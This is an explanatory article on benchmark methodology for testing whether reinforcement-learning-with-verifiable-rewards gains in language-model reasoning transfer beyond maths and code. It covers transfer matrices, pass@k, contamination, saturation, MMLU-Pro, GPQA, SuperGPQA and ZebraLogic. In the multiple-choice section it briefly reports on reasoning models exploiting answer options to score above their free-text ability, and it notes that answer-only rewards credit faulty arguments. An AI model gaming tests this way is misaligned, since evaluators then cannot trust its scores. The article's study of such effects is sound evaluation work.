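# Choosing Held-Out Benchmarks to Test Whether Reinforcement-Learning Gains in Reasoning Transfer

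## What it means for a reasoning gain to transfer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by rewarding answers that match a known correct result, as checked by a program or a second model. Developers apply it mostly to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and it raises test scores in those subjects, often by a wide margin. The gain *transfers* if the model also gets better at kinds of problems it did not practise during RLVR, for example if training on competition mathematics also helps with logic puzzles or contract law. Researchers look for transfer with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) from outside the training domain, which is the kind of problem the model practised.

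The question matters because papers often draw conclusions about "reasoning" without qualification, from evidence that is much narrower. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) and *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) both point out that the great majority of work in this area trains and tests only on maths and code.

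The same training run can show strong transfer or none, depending on which benchmark is used to test it. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition maths problems. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, while its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed at 43.4%.

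### How the training works

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not consistently answer questions. Developers often then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written example answers.

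*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots scored answers with a learned model of human preferences. *Tülu 3* replaced that model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The chatbot being trained with RLVR is not given example answers to imitate.

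In one step of the training, the model might be given the problem "What is the sum of the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20?", whose answer is 63. It writes 16 solutions, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Each solution should end with its answer in a box, which a program compares with 63. If four solutions match, they get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. The algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then subtracts the group's average reward (0.25) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43). This gives every correct solution a score of about +1.73 and every wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns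 nothing from the correctness reward on that problem.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 problems in each. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same loop works for any task that has a checker, and *ReSyn* (2026) runs it on automatically generated reasoning tasks. The correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches 63 through a faulty argument is rewarded as much as a sound one.

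The *starting model* is the model just before RLVR, which may already have had other training after pretraining. DeepSeek took the model behind the AIME figures straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues put SFT and a round of preference training in between. Comparing their RLVR-trained model with the pretrained one would credit RLVR with whatever those stages had added.

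### Transfer gain and transfer matrix

The transfer gain on an out-of-domain benchmark is a subtraction:

transfer gain = score of the trained model − score of the starting model

When a domain has several benchmarks, the average gain depends on how each benchmark is weighted. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark's gain by its number of questions times the number of runs. They ran the 30 questions of AIME 2024 sixteen times and the 500 questions of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, once, so AIME 2024 carries almost as much weight (480) as MATH-500 (500).

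Repeating the experiment with different training domains gives a transfer matrix, with training domains as rows and test domains as columns. The numbers below are invented and show gains in percentage points over the same starting model.

| | Tested on maths | Tested on logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on maths** | +15 | +2 |
| **Trained on logic puzzles** | +6 | +28 |

The +15 and +28 are gains in the training domain, and the +2 and +6 are transfer gains. Comparing results within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because each column holds results from a single test, while a point may be much harder to gain on one test than on the other. Logic training raises the maths score by 6 points, which is 40% of the 15-point gain from maths training. Maths training raises the logic score by 2 points, which is 7% of the 28-point gain from logic training. In this invented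 example, transfer is stronger from logic to maths than the reverse, which an experiment with maths training alone could not have shown. Cheng and colleagues filled in a real matrix of this kind for six domains.

### Three senses of "held out"

A held-out benchmark is one whose questions did not appear in training. The term covers questions at three quite different distances from the training problems.

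The shortest transfer is to new questions of the same kind. Lambert and colleagues trained on the training part of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and tested on its test part. A gain there shows that the model did more than memorise its exercises. A more demanding test uses harder questions of the same kind. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, took models trained on GSM8K and school-competition problems and tested them on AIME 2024. This measures how far a skill extends within mathematics. Only a different kind of problem, such as the legal and medical questions that Hu and colleagues gave to maths-trained models, tests transfer across domains.

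An experiment with SFT shows how little can be proved by transfer over the shortest distance, to unseen questions from the same benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen, but stayed flat on a separate benchmark of detective puzzles. They call this "shallow generalization". However, the detective puzzles were a poor control because the model scored 28% on them, where guessing gives about 24%, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

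Lambert and colleagues use "unseen" in another sense, for a suite whose scores they did not look at while making design choices. This guards against tuning a recipe to the test, but the suite includes a mathematics benchmark, and mathematics was part of their RLVR training.

The boundaries between domains are also a matter of judgement. Hu and colleagues count maths and code as separate domains but group them as "structured" reasoning, in contrast to law, finance and medicine. Yin and colleagues group maths, science and code as "verifiable", in contrast to open conversation. If training on maths improves code, the gain counts as transfer when code has its own column in the matrix, but as an in-domain gain when both share a column for "problems with exact answers".

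### One attempt or many

Because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, a score needs a stated number of attempts. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it: draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

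pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the problem above, with 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or about 73%. The gap can be large on whole benchmarks as well. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR beat their starting models at pass@1 but fell behind once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but does not enable it to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes this conclusion. Pass@256 measures only the net change,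 and tracking individual problems during training showed that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable. Hu and colleagues report their transfer gains at pass@1, so a positive result is consistent with either view. For someone who will ask the model only once, reliability is most of what matters.

High values of k are no help on multiple-choice benchmarks. With four options, pure guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99%.

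### What a measured gain is made of

If a model trained on maths gains eight points on a benchmark, it may be reasoning better. The score can also rise because the model formats its answers differently, because it recalls memorised answers, or by chance. Usually, several of these causes contribute at once.

A *format gain* comes from giving answers in a form the scorer can read. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer-matching simple but brittle, since a model may solve a problem and still write the result in the wrong form. A starting model that ends with "so the total is sixty-three" gets no credit from a program looking for a boxed number. RLVR rewards using the box from the first step, and DeepSeek added a separate reward for layout with the same weight as the one for correctness. This complicates tests of transfer, because a learned layout carries over to any subject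 whose tests use it.

Yin and colleagues separated gains in formatting from gains in reasoning on MATH-500. Their maths-trained model rose 8.2 points, from 71.6% to 79.8%. Answers with sound reasoning but the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Better formatting therefore accounts for 1.2 points of the gain, and fewer reasoning errors account for 7.0. They published no such breakdown for HumanEval, where it would be at least as useful. On that benchmark, training on maths problems, on general web questions and on chat prompts each added between 23.8 and 25.7 points. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence of transfer, and it may well be, but one would also expect near-identical gains from such different training if the pretrained model had been losing points for not answering in the expected format.

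A model can recall benchmark answers because of *contamination*, the presence of benchmark questions, answers or near copies in its training data, including pretraining data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from rewordings with the same meaning, and also counts training on other questions from the same benchmark. The definition used here excludes that last category, which would make even the ordinary GSM8K split count as contamination. Memorised answers do not affect the measured gain if they raise the scores of the starting model and the trained model equally. They do affect it if RLVR itself makes the model recall them more often, a mechanism that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines. This could account for some of the 7.0 points, since Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*,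 found that several other Qwen models had apparently memorised much of MATH-500. Recall is a less likely explanation for the same model's rise from 7.7% to 14.3% across the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026, because the 2026 exam is newer than the model.

Chance can also produce an apparent gain. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-ran nine models twenty times each, changing only the random seed. Pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, and it varied most on small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

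A good choice of benchmark separates these components. A test removes most of the format gain if its answer format differs from that of the training problems or its scorer accepts any sensible layout. Questions written after the developers collected their training data leave little for the model to recall. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise from sampling the model's answers, but only adding more questions reduces the noise from which questions are on the test. A gain that remains after all these controls is decent evidence of better reasoning.

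### Room to move

A benchmark can also fail to show a real gain. One cause is *saturation*, where models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which better models may still overcome. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed saturation.

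A high starting score limits the gain that a benchmark can measure. In the largest model trained by Lambert and colleagues, the RLVR stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9% to 67.3%, and the score on GSM8K from 94.2% to 95.5%. The GSM8K score could not have risen by more than 5.8 points, because it started at 94.2%.

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the models being compared. Hu and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answers every AIME 2025 question correctly, so that exam can no longer show an improvement in models of its class. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that Tu and colleagues re-tested scored 34% on the same exam, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A test can also be too hard. When the starting model scores barely above guessing, as it did on the detective puzzles, a modest improvement can't be distinguished from noise.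 A zero in a transfer matrix is therefore hard to interpret without the starting model's score.

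## Exam-style question sets such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA

Researchers often test maths-trained models outside maths with multiple-choice exams, usually MMLU-Pro, GPQA or SuperGPQA. These exams cover many subjects, and a program can grade each answer by comparing one letter with the answer key. All three lean towards science, and much of that science is calculation, so a rise in the overall score after maths training may come from questions that resemble the training problems.

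### The making of MMLU-Pro

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. By 2024 the best models scored between 86% and 89%, which made them hard to tell apart. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder successor, with 12,032 questions in 14 broader subjects.

Wang and colleagues ran eight small language models on the original MMLU questions and dropped every question that more than four models answered correctly. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, including 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the maths questions. They then added problems from a website of worked science and engineering exercises, TheoremQA (problems that each require a theorem) and SciBench (college science problems).

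Most of the added problems came with worked solutions but no answer options. GPT-4-Turbo extracted a short answer from each solution and wrote three wrong options. It then wrote six more wrong options for every question, old and new, to bring the total to ten. Human experts reviewed the result in two rounds. In the first, they checked the answers and removed unsuitable questions, such as those that needed an image. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged "wrong" options that might be right, and the experts deleted the ones that were. These deletions left 17% of the questions with fewer than ten options, so random guessing scores about 11%.

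| Subject | Questions | Share from the old MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1,351 | 63% |
| Physics | 1,299 | 32% |
| Chemistry | 1,132 | 16% |
| Law | 1,101 | 100% |
| Engineering | 969 | 7% |
| Other | 924 | 100% |
| Economics | 844 | 53% |
| Health | 818 | 100% |
| Psychology | 798 | 62% |
| Business | 789 | 20% |
| Biology | 717 | 31% |
| Philosophy | 499 | 100% |
| Computer science | 410 | 67% |
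| History | 381 | 100% |

The filter and the additions both raised the share of maths, physics, chemistry and engineering questions, which went from 15% in the original MMLU to 39% in MMLU-Pro.

### Evidence that it needs reasoning

The main evidence that MMLU-Pro questions need reasoning comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working before answering. On MMLU-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.5% when it answered directly and 72.6% with written working, a gain of 19 points. On the original MMLU, the same change added 1.5 points, and it lowered the scores of some smaller models. This contrast is convincing for the benchmark as a whole, but the 19-point gain is an average over all subjects. Calculation-heavy subjects probably gained more than the average, so the result does not establish that law or history questions need much reasoning.

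Wang and colleagues also had experts examine 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. The experts attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to errors in calculation. With so few cases, the difference between 39% and 35% could easily be due to chance.

The categories are also hard to apply. In one question, a buyer pays $50 down on a $1,650 car and then a total of $1,840 in monthly instalments over two years, and the task is to find the annual interest rate. GPT-4o calculated interest on $1,650 instead of $1,600 and chose 15.2%. The experts classed this as missing financial knowledge, though forgetting to subtract the deposit looks at least as much like a lapse in reasoning. The official answer, 14.4%, comes from a textbook shortcut. The standard loan formula gives about 13.8%, which isn't among the options.

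### Why the overall score misleads after maths training

Suppose that RLVR on maths raises a model's scores in maths, physics, chemistry and engineering by 10 points each and changes nothing else. Those subjects hold 4,751 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, so the overall score rises by 3.9 points. A paper could report this as a gain on a 14-subject benchmark, although only four subjects improved. If law and history scores also fell by 8 points each, the overall score would still rise by 3.0 points.

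This split understates how much of the benchmark is quantitative, because some of the other ten subjects also contain plenty of calculation. The car-loan problem, for instance, counts as business. Adding business and computer science to the four quantitative subjects brings the total to 49% of the benchmark.

Two models with nearly equal overall scores can have very different abilities. In published results, InternMath-20B-Plus, a model specialised for mathematics, scored 37.1% overall, and Llama-2-70B, a general model from Meta, scored 37.5%. InternMath scored higher in maths (56.1% to 26.8%) but lower in history (20.5% to 45.9%) and law (15.2% to 28.6%). The models had different pretraining, so these gaps are not transfer gains, and specialisation may not have caused all of them.

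A transfer study that uses MMLU-Pro needs to report scores by subject for both the starting model and the trained one. Law and history are the clearest tests of distant transfer, since their questions come entirely from the original MMLU and involve almost no calculation. History's score is noisier because it has only 381 questions, compared with 1,101 for law. Health and philosophy questions also come entirely from the original MMLU and can serve as further checks.

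### GPQA and its Diamond subset

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023 to be hard even for people with a search engine. Specialists who had or were working towards a PhD wrote four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A second specialist in the same field tried each question and gave feedback, and a third tried it after the writer had revised it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question with unrestricted web access, spending more than 35 minutes on it on average.

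Across all the questions collected, the specialists who checked them got 65% right, or 74% after discounting answers in which they had made a clear mistake. The non-specialists got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Most studies use GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To be included, a question had to be answered correctly by at most one of three non-specialists. Both specialists who checked it also had to answer correctly, unless one of them had made a demonstrable mistake. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard page from a model-testing company, lists human scores on Diamond of 65% for specialists and 34% for non-specialists, but those figures are for the full GPQA set. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, lists 81.3% for specialists on Diamond. That figure is partly circular, because questions were selected partly on whether specialists answered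 them correctly.

GPQA is a weaker test of distant transfer than the difficulty of its questions suggests. It has no questions on law, history or other humanities, and many of its physics questions require derivations that appear in another form in maths training. If a maths-trained model improves on GPQA, the gain is best read as transfer from maths to science.

### Knowledge, reasoning or elimination

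A model's score on these exams can rise because it has more knowledge, reasons better with the knowledge it has, or is better at ruling out wrong options.

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an opinion essay, argues that GPQA mostly measures the retrieval of obscure information. The way Rein and colleagues selected questions lends this some support, since a physicist who fails a biology question may not know the relevant biology. But scores also depend on how long a model reasons, which does not change what it knows. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 79.6% without extended reasoning and 85.9% with it. Most models with results in both modes gain similarly, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with extended reasoning. The prompt asks for step-by-step working in either mode, so the gap probably understates how much reasoning contributes.

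Because reasoning time matters this much, evaluators need to hold it fixed when they compare a starting model with a trained one. Vals AI recorded 86.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while the UK government's *GPQA* evaluation page recorded 65.2% for the same model. The most likely explanation is that the two evaluations used different reasoning settings.

In a transfer experiment, new knowledge is the least likely cause of a gain. RLVR on maths problems teaches the model no chemistry facts, so a better chemistry score must come from using existing knowledge more effectively, handling the answer options better, or formatting. This reasoning does not apply to comparisons of released models, whose training data may differ entirely.

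Elimination is harder to dismiss. In one sample question that evaluators show to models before the GPQA test, the task is to find the energy of a quantum state and the number of states that share this energy. The four options combine two energies with two counts, 3 and 10. A model that recognises the right energy but can't work out the count has a 50% chance of getting full marks.

A model can raise its multiple-choice score by learning to rule out wrong options, even if it solves no more questions outright. Suppose it knows the answers to 20% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. It scores 20 + 80/4 = 40%. If training teaches it to rule out one wrong option on each of the other questions, it scores 20 + 80/3 = 46.7%, a gain of 6.7 points. With ten options, as on most MMLU-Pro questions, the same improvement adds only 0.9 points (from 28.0% to 28.9%). MMLU-Pro is therefore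 less exposed to this effect, unless the wrong options GPT-4-Turbo wrote are so implausible that a model can discard several at once.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain by eliminating wrong options. They took groups of questions that shared a context, such as a passage, pooled all the options into one list, and asked the model to match each question with its answer. For five four-option questions, this lowers the chance of guessing the whole group correctly from about one in a thousand to about one in two million. A model that recognises the right answers should lose nothing, so they treat any loss as credit that the original format gave for elimination. All eighteen models they tested lost accuracy, and the weakest lost the most. Many transfer studies use small, weak models, so elimination is a bigger concern in those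 studies than on leaderboards.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options scored well above their own free-text results, because they used information in the options. This is compatible with the finding about weak models, which have more questions on which a lucky guess can help, while strong models can work backwards from the options, for example by substituting each one into an equation. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to ability when models reasoned before seeing the options. A transfer study could use that procedure for questions that make sense without their options.

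Law questions need to be run with the question text removed, before and after RLVR, to check whether training has made the model better at guessing from the answer options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether models could answer legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone. After the items that one model could guess were removed, that model scored 20.4% on the rest, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. Most of the other models gained almost nothing from the options. The weakness therefore depends on the model, and filtering with one model does not protect against another.

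Eliminating options can involve real reasoning, such as rejecting an answer because its units are wrong. But someone who asks a model about a contract will rarely supply ten possible answers, so a gain that depends on the options is weak evidence of better performance in that setting.

### SuperGPQA

*SuperGPQA* (2025) covers far more fields than GPQA and does not reuse its questions. It has 26,529 questions in 285 specialised fields, including agriculture, light industry and military science, with at least 50 questions per field and an average of 9.67 options per question. Experts chose the sources, mostly textbooks and exercise websites. Students from leading Chinese universities rewrote the material as multiple-choice questions, which language models and experts then checked in several stages.

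The questions cover a wide range of disciplines, but unevenly. Science, engineering and medicine supply 77% of them, and history has 674. The benchmark also includes a count of the questions in each discipline that require calculation, which make up 66% in science and 55% in engineering, but 1% in history and under 1% in law. Researchers can use these counts to measure directly how far each discipline is from maths training, which they can only infer from subject names in MMLU-Pro.

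The weighting can change which model scores higher. When every question counted equally, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model run at its highest effort setting, scored 55.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.2%. When the 13 disciplines counted equally, o3-mini scored 48.3% and Claude scored 53.2%. In science, o3-mini scored 61.7%, but in history it scored only 36.8%, compared with Claude's 53.6%.

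The scores also include a model before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base on verifiable problems such as maths and code. On *SuperGPQA*, R1-Zero scored 30 points higher than V3-Base in science and 28 points higher in history. Taken at face value, the gain transferred almost completely to history, a subject with hardly any calculation.

The test conditions differed, however. V3-Base saw five example questions and could write up to about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), while R1-Zero saw no examples and could write about 32,000. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base and tested without examples, may be a fairer comparison. R1-Zero beat it by 12 points in science and 11 in history. Ordinary chat training could therefore produce well over half of the apparent gain, which suggests that V3-Base lost points for reasons other than poor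 reasoning. R1-Zero's remaining lead is still about as large in history as in science, which is some evidence of broad transfer, but the longer answer limit also favoured R1-Zero.

### Errors in the answer keys

An earlier audit cited in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that about 6.7% of the answers in the original MMLU are wrong, with errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. New benchmarks often inherit such mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced errors that developers had copied unchanged from older sets into newer ones.

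MMLU-Pro took 57% of its questions from MMLU, but its reviewers caught 350 wrong answers among them, and another 483 among the questions from the exercise website. Wrong answer keys accounted for 2% of the GPT-4o errors that the experts examined, which would correspond to about 0.5% of all questions. The true rate is probably higher, since this method finds a wrong key only when GPT-4o disagreed with it.

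Exercise websites are also a problematic source of questions. *SuperGPQA* found that some published wrong solutions, and that leading models often reproduced both the wrong answer and the faulty working, apparently because they had memorised them. MMLU-Pro took a third of its questions from an exercise website, and reinforcement-learning datasets may draw on the same material.

LabIndex reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA-Diamond's questions, or 16 of 198, may be invalid. A model that scores 96% gets only about eight questions wrong, so if the estimate is right, it must match the answer key on at least half of the invalid ones. Some of these questions may be badly worded but still answerable. When the model matches the key on the others, it is predicting the question-writer's mistakes or recalling the key.

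Wrong answer keys are a minor problem for most transfer studies. They affect the starting model and the trained model alike, and they matter most for scores near the top of the scale, which small models rarely reach.

### Where models stand in late 2026

The best models have saturated GPQA-Diamond. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and LLM Reference, which collects benchmark results, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% from an October 2026 run. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, after 26 models passed 90%. Qwen 3.8 27B, a mid-sized model, reached 88.9%, so saturation is no longer confined to the largest systems.

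The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* is 89.8%, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a November 2025 model. The list probably omits the strongest current models, because the company has since replaced the benchmark in its main index, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. SuperGPQA leaves more room for improvement. Its top score on LLM Stats, another leaderboard site, is 71.6%, from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, although the site ranks only 30 models. LLM Stats also lists 25,957 questions for SuperGPQA instead of 26,529, so anyone comparing scores should check that they come from the same version.

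The small models common in transfer studies have the opposite problem on GPQA-Diamond, where some score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Wizwand's *Expert-level Science Question Answering on GPQA Diamond*, a compilation of published results, lists versions of Qwen2.5-7B at between 28% and 36%. The base model's 33.8% and the instruction-tuned model's 36.4% differ by five questions. Qwen3-4B-Base, whose score Yin and colleagues found unchanged after maths training, started at 43.4%, so its score had room to rise or fall. However, a 198-question test can miss a change of several points.

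MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA separate small models better. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-2B scored 15.9%, Mistral-7B 30.9% and Llama-3-8B 35.4%. On SuperGPQA, the Qwen2.5 base models' scores rise with size, from 17.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 25.4% at 7 billion and 33.2% at 32 billion. SuperGPQA scores also change after reinforcement learning. Wizwand's *Scientific Reasoning on SuperGPQA (Accuracy)* lists Qwen3-8B-Base at 31.8% before training and about 35% after each of two different runs. A third run, which generated its practice answers at lower numerical precision, ended at 30.3%.

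Scores are harder to interpret in the subjects that matter most for distant transfer. In MMLU-Pro law, Llama-3-8B scored 19.6% and Mistral-7B 20.7%, not far above guessing, so an unchanged law score from a model of that class may only mean that the questions were too hard for it. The same models scored 36.2% and 32.6% in history, which leaves more room for change in either direction, but history has only a third as many questions, so a change is harder to detect.

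## Logic puzzles, programming problems and competition mathematics

Logic puzzles, programming problems and contest maths problems need much less specialist knowledge than many questions in the previous section's multiple-choice exams. They offer no answer options, so the model has to construct the whole answer, which a program can usually still check.

Logic puzzles, programming problems and competition mathematics can each serve as a transfer test, depending on what the model was trained on. AIME is an in-domain test for a model trained on maths and an out-of-domain test for one trained on code or logic puzzles.

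### A small logic puzzle

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, built a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, the kind often called zebra puzzles or Einstein's riddle. Their worked example has three houses in a row, numbered from left to right. Each house has a different occupant (Arnold, Eric or Peter), drink (milk, tea or water) and hobby (cooking, gardening or photography). There are six clues:

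1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric is the milk drinker.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

By clue 4, the milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so he can't live in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2. The milk drinker, Eric, therefore lives in house 3, and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold can't be in house 1 (clue 1) or in Eric's house, so he lives in house 2 and drinks water. Peter therefore lives in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer can't be in house 1 (clue 3) or house 2, where the cook lives, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

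| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| **Drink** | Tea | Water | Milk |
| **Hobby** | Gardening | Cooking | Photography |

Every clue is necessary. Without clue 3, for example, Peter could be the photographer and Eric the gardener.

### How the generator makes puzzles

The generator starts from the solution. It picks a set of attributes, fills in the grid at random, and lists all the clues that are true of that grid. The clues come from a few fixed types, such as "this value is in house 3", "these two values share a house" and "there is one house between them".

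The generator then removes clues one at a time. After each removal, a solver (a program that searches for every grid consistent with the clues) checks whether the original solution is still the only one. If it isn't, the generator puts the clue back. The process ends when removing any remaining clue would allow another solution. The generator tries to remove the most direct clues more often, which keeps the puzzles from becoming too easy.

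A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, because each attribute's N values can be arranged in N! orders. The example above has (3!)^3 = 216. Lin and colleagues made 40 puzzles for each of the 25 combinations of two to six houses and two to six attributes. The smallest puzzles have 4 possible grids and the largest have about 1.4 × 10^17.

The number of possible grids is only a rough guide to difficulty, because good clues can make a large puzzle easy. Lin and colleagues also ran a standard solver, Z3, on each puzzle 32 times and recorded the average number of *conflicts*, the points at which the solver reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. Straightforward deduction usually solves a puzzle with no conflicts. Most of the models they tested struggled beyond 20 conflicts, or beyond about ten million possible grids. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive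 on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) introduced ZebraLogic-Hard, a set whose puzzles have about as many possible grids as the original's but produce far more conflicts.

The percentages of puzzles solved in early 2025 show how steeply scores fall with size:

| Possible grids | Puzzles | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 320 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 39.4 |
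| 1,000 to 1 million | 280 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 200 | 78.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Over 10 billion | 200 | 42.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 36.2 | 12.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B solved about 128 ZebraLogic puzzles, all but about two of them in the smallest group. For a starting model of that strength, the benchmark effectively tests only the 320 small puzzles, so a transfer study should report results for each group separately.

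### What a ZebraLogic score depends on

ZebraLogic is a good test of deduction because its puzzles require hardly any knowledge and are difficult to solve by guessing. Filling in the grids at random, using each value once, would solve about 2% of the puzzles, whereas guessing on a four-option exam would answer 25% of the questions correctly.

The difficulty of these logic puzzles lies mostly in searching for the solution rather than in understanding the clues. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) had language models translate the clues into a formal description for a conventional solver. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 70.9% of the puzzles unaided and 92.7% with the solver. On the largest group, its score rose from 6.5% to 85.5%.

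Three features of the scoring can distort a transfer gain. The most serious is the limit on answer length. Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed unaided models 4,096 tokens. The 70.9% came from the "instruct" version of Qwen3, while the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored only 35.5%. Running out of tokens seems a more likely cause than the one they suggest, which is that long reasoning leads the model to focus on irrelevant details. The thinking version solved 92% of the smallest puzzles but none of the 400 with more than a million possible grids, and Lin and colleagues found that another reasoning model, o1-preview, used about 5,300 reasoning tokens per puzzle on average.

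This is a problem for transfer studies because RLVR can make answers longer. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes a short phase of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 maths problems, after which the model used about 1.5 times as many tokens. Under a tight token limit, a model could get better at deduction and still score lower on ZebraLogic. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many answers hit the limit.

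The answer format also distorts scores. The model has to return the grid in JSON, a structured text format for data, and a model trained to put one number in a box has not practiced this. Lin and colleagues include one worked example in the prompt, which helps, but parsing can still fail completely. Because of a parsing error, Skaisgiris and colleagues have no score for Devstral Small 2 without the solver, though it reached 97.9% with the solver.

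A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right. GPT-4o filled in 50.3% of cells correctly but solved only 31.7% of puzzles. Accuracy per cell can therefore show improvements too small to add many solved puzzles, though a model that guesses also scores higher on that measure.

The public ZebraLogic leaderboard is out of date. When Skaisgiris and colleagues checked it in June 2026, the top entry was still o3-mini, from January 2025, with 91.7%. Today's best models would probably score close to the maximum. The same researchers have published ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 larger puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes. It is too hard for most transfer studies. Four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters, working unaided with about 30,000 tokens, solved at most 1.3% of the puzzles.

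### LiveCodeBench and the use of release dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) used 511 programming problems from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024. Each problem asks for a program that turns a given input into the right output. Each is also marked with its contest date, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems that appeared after the model's training data ends.

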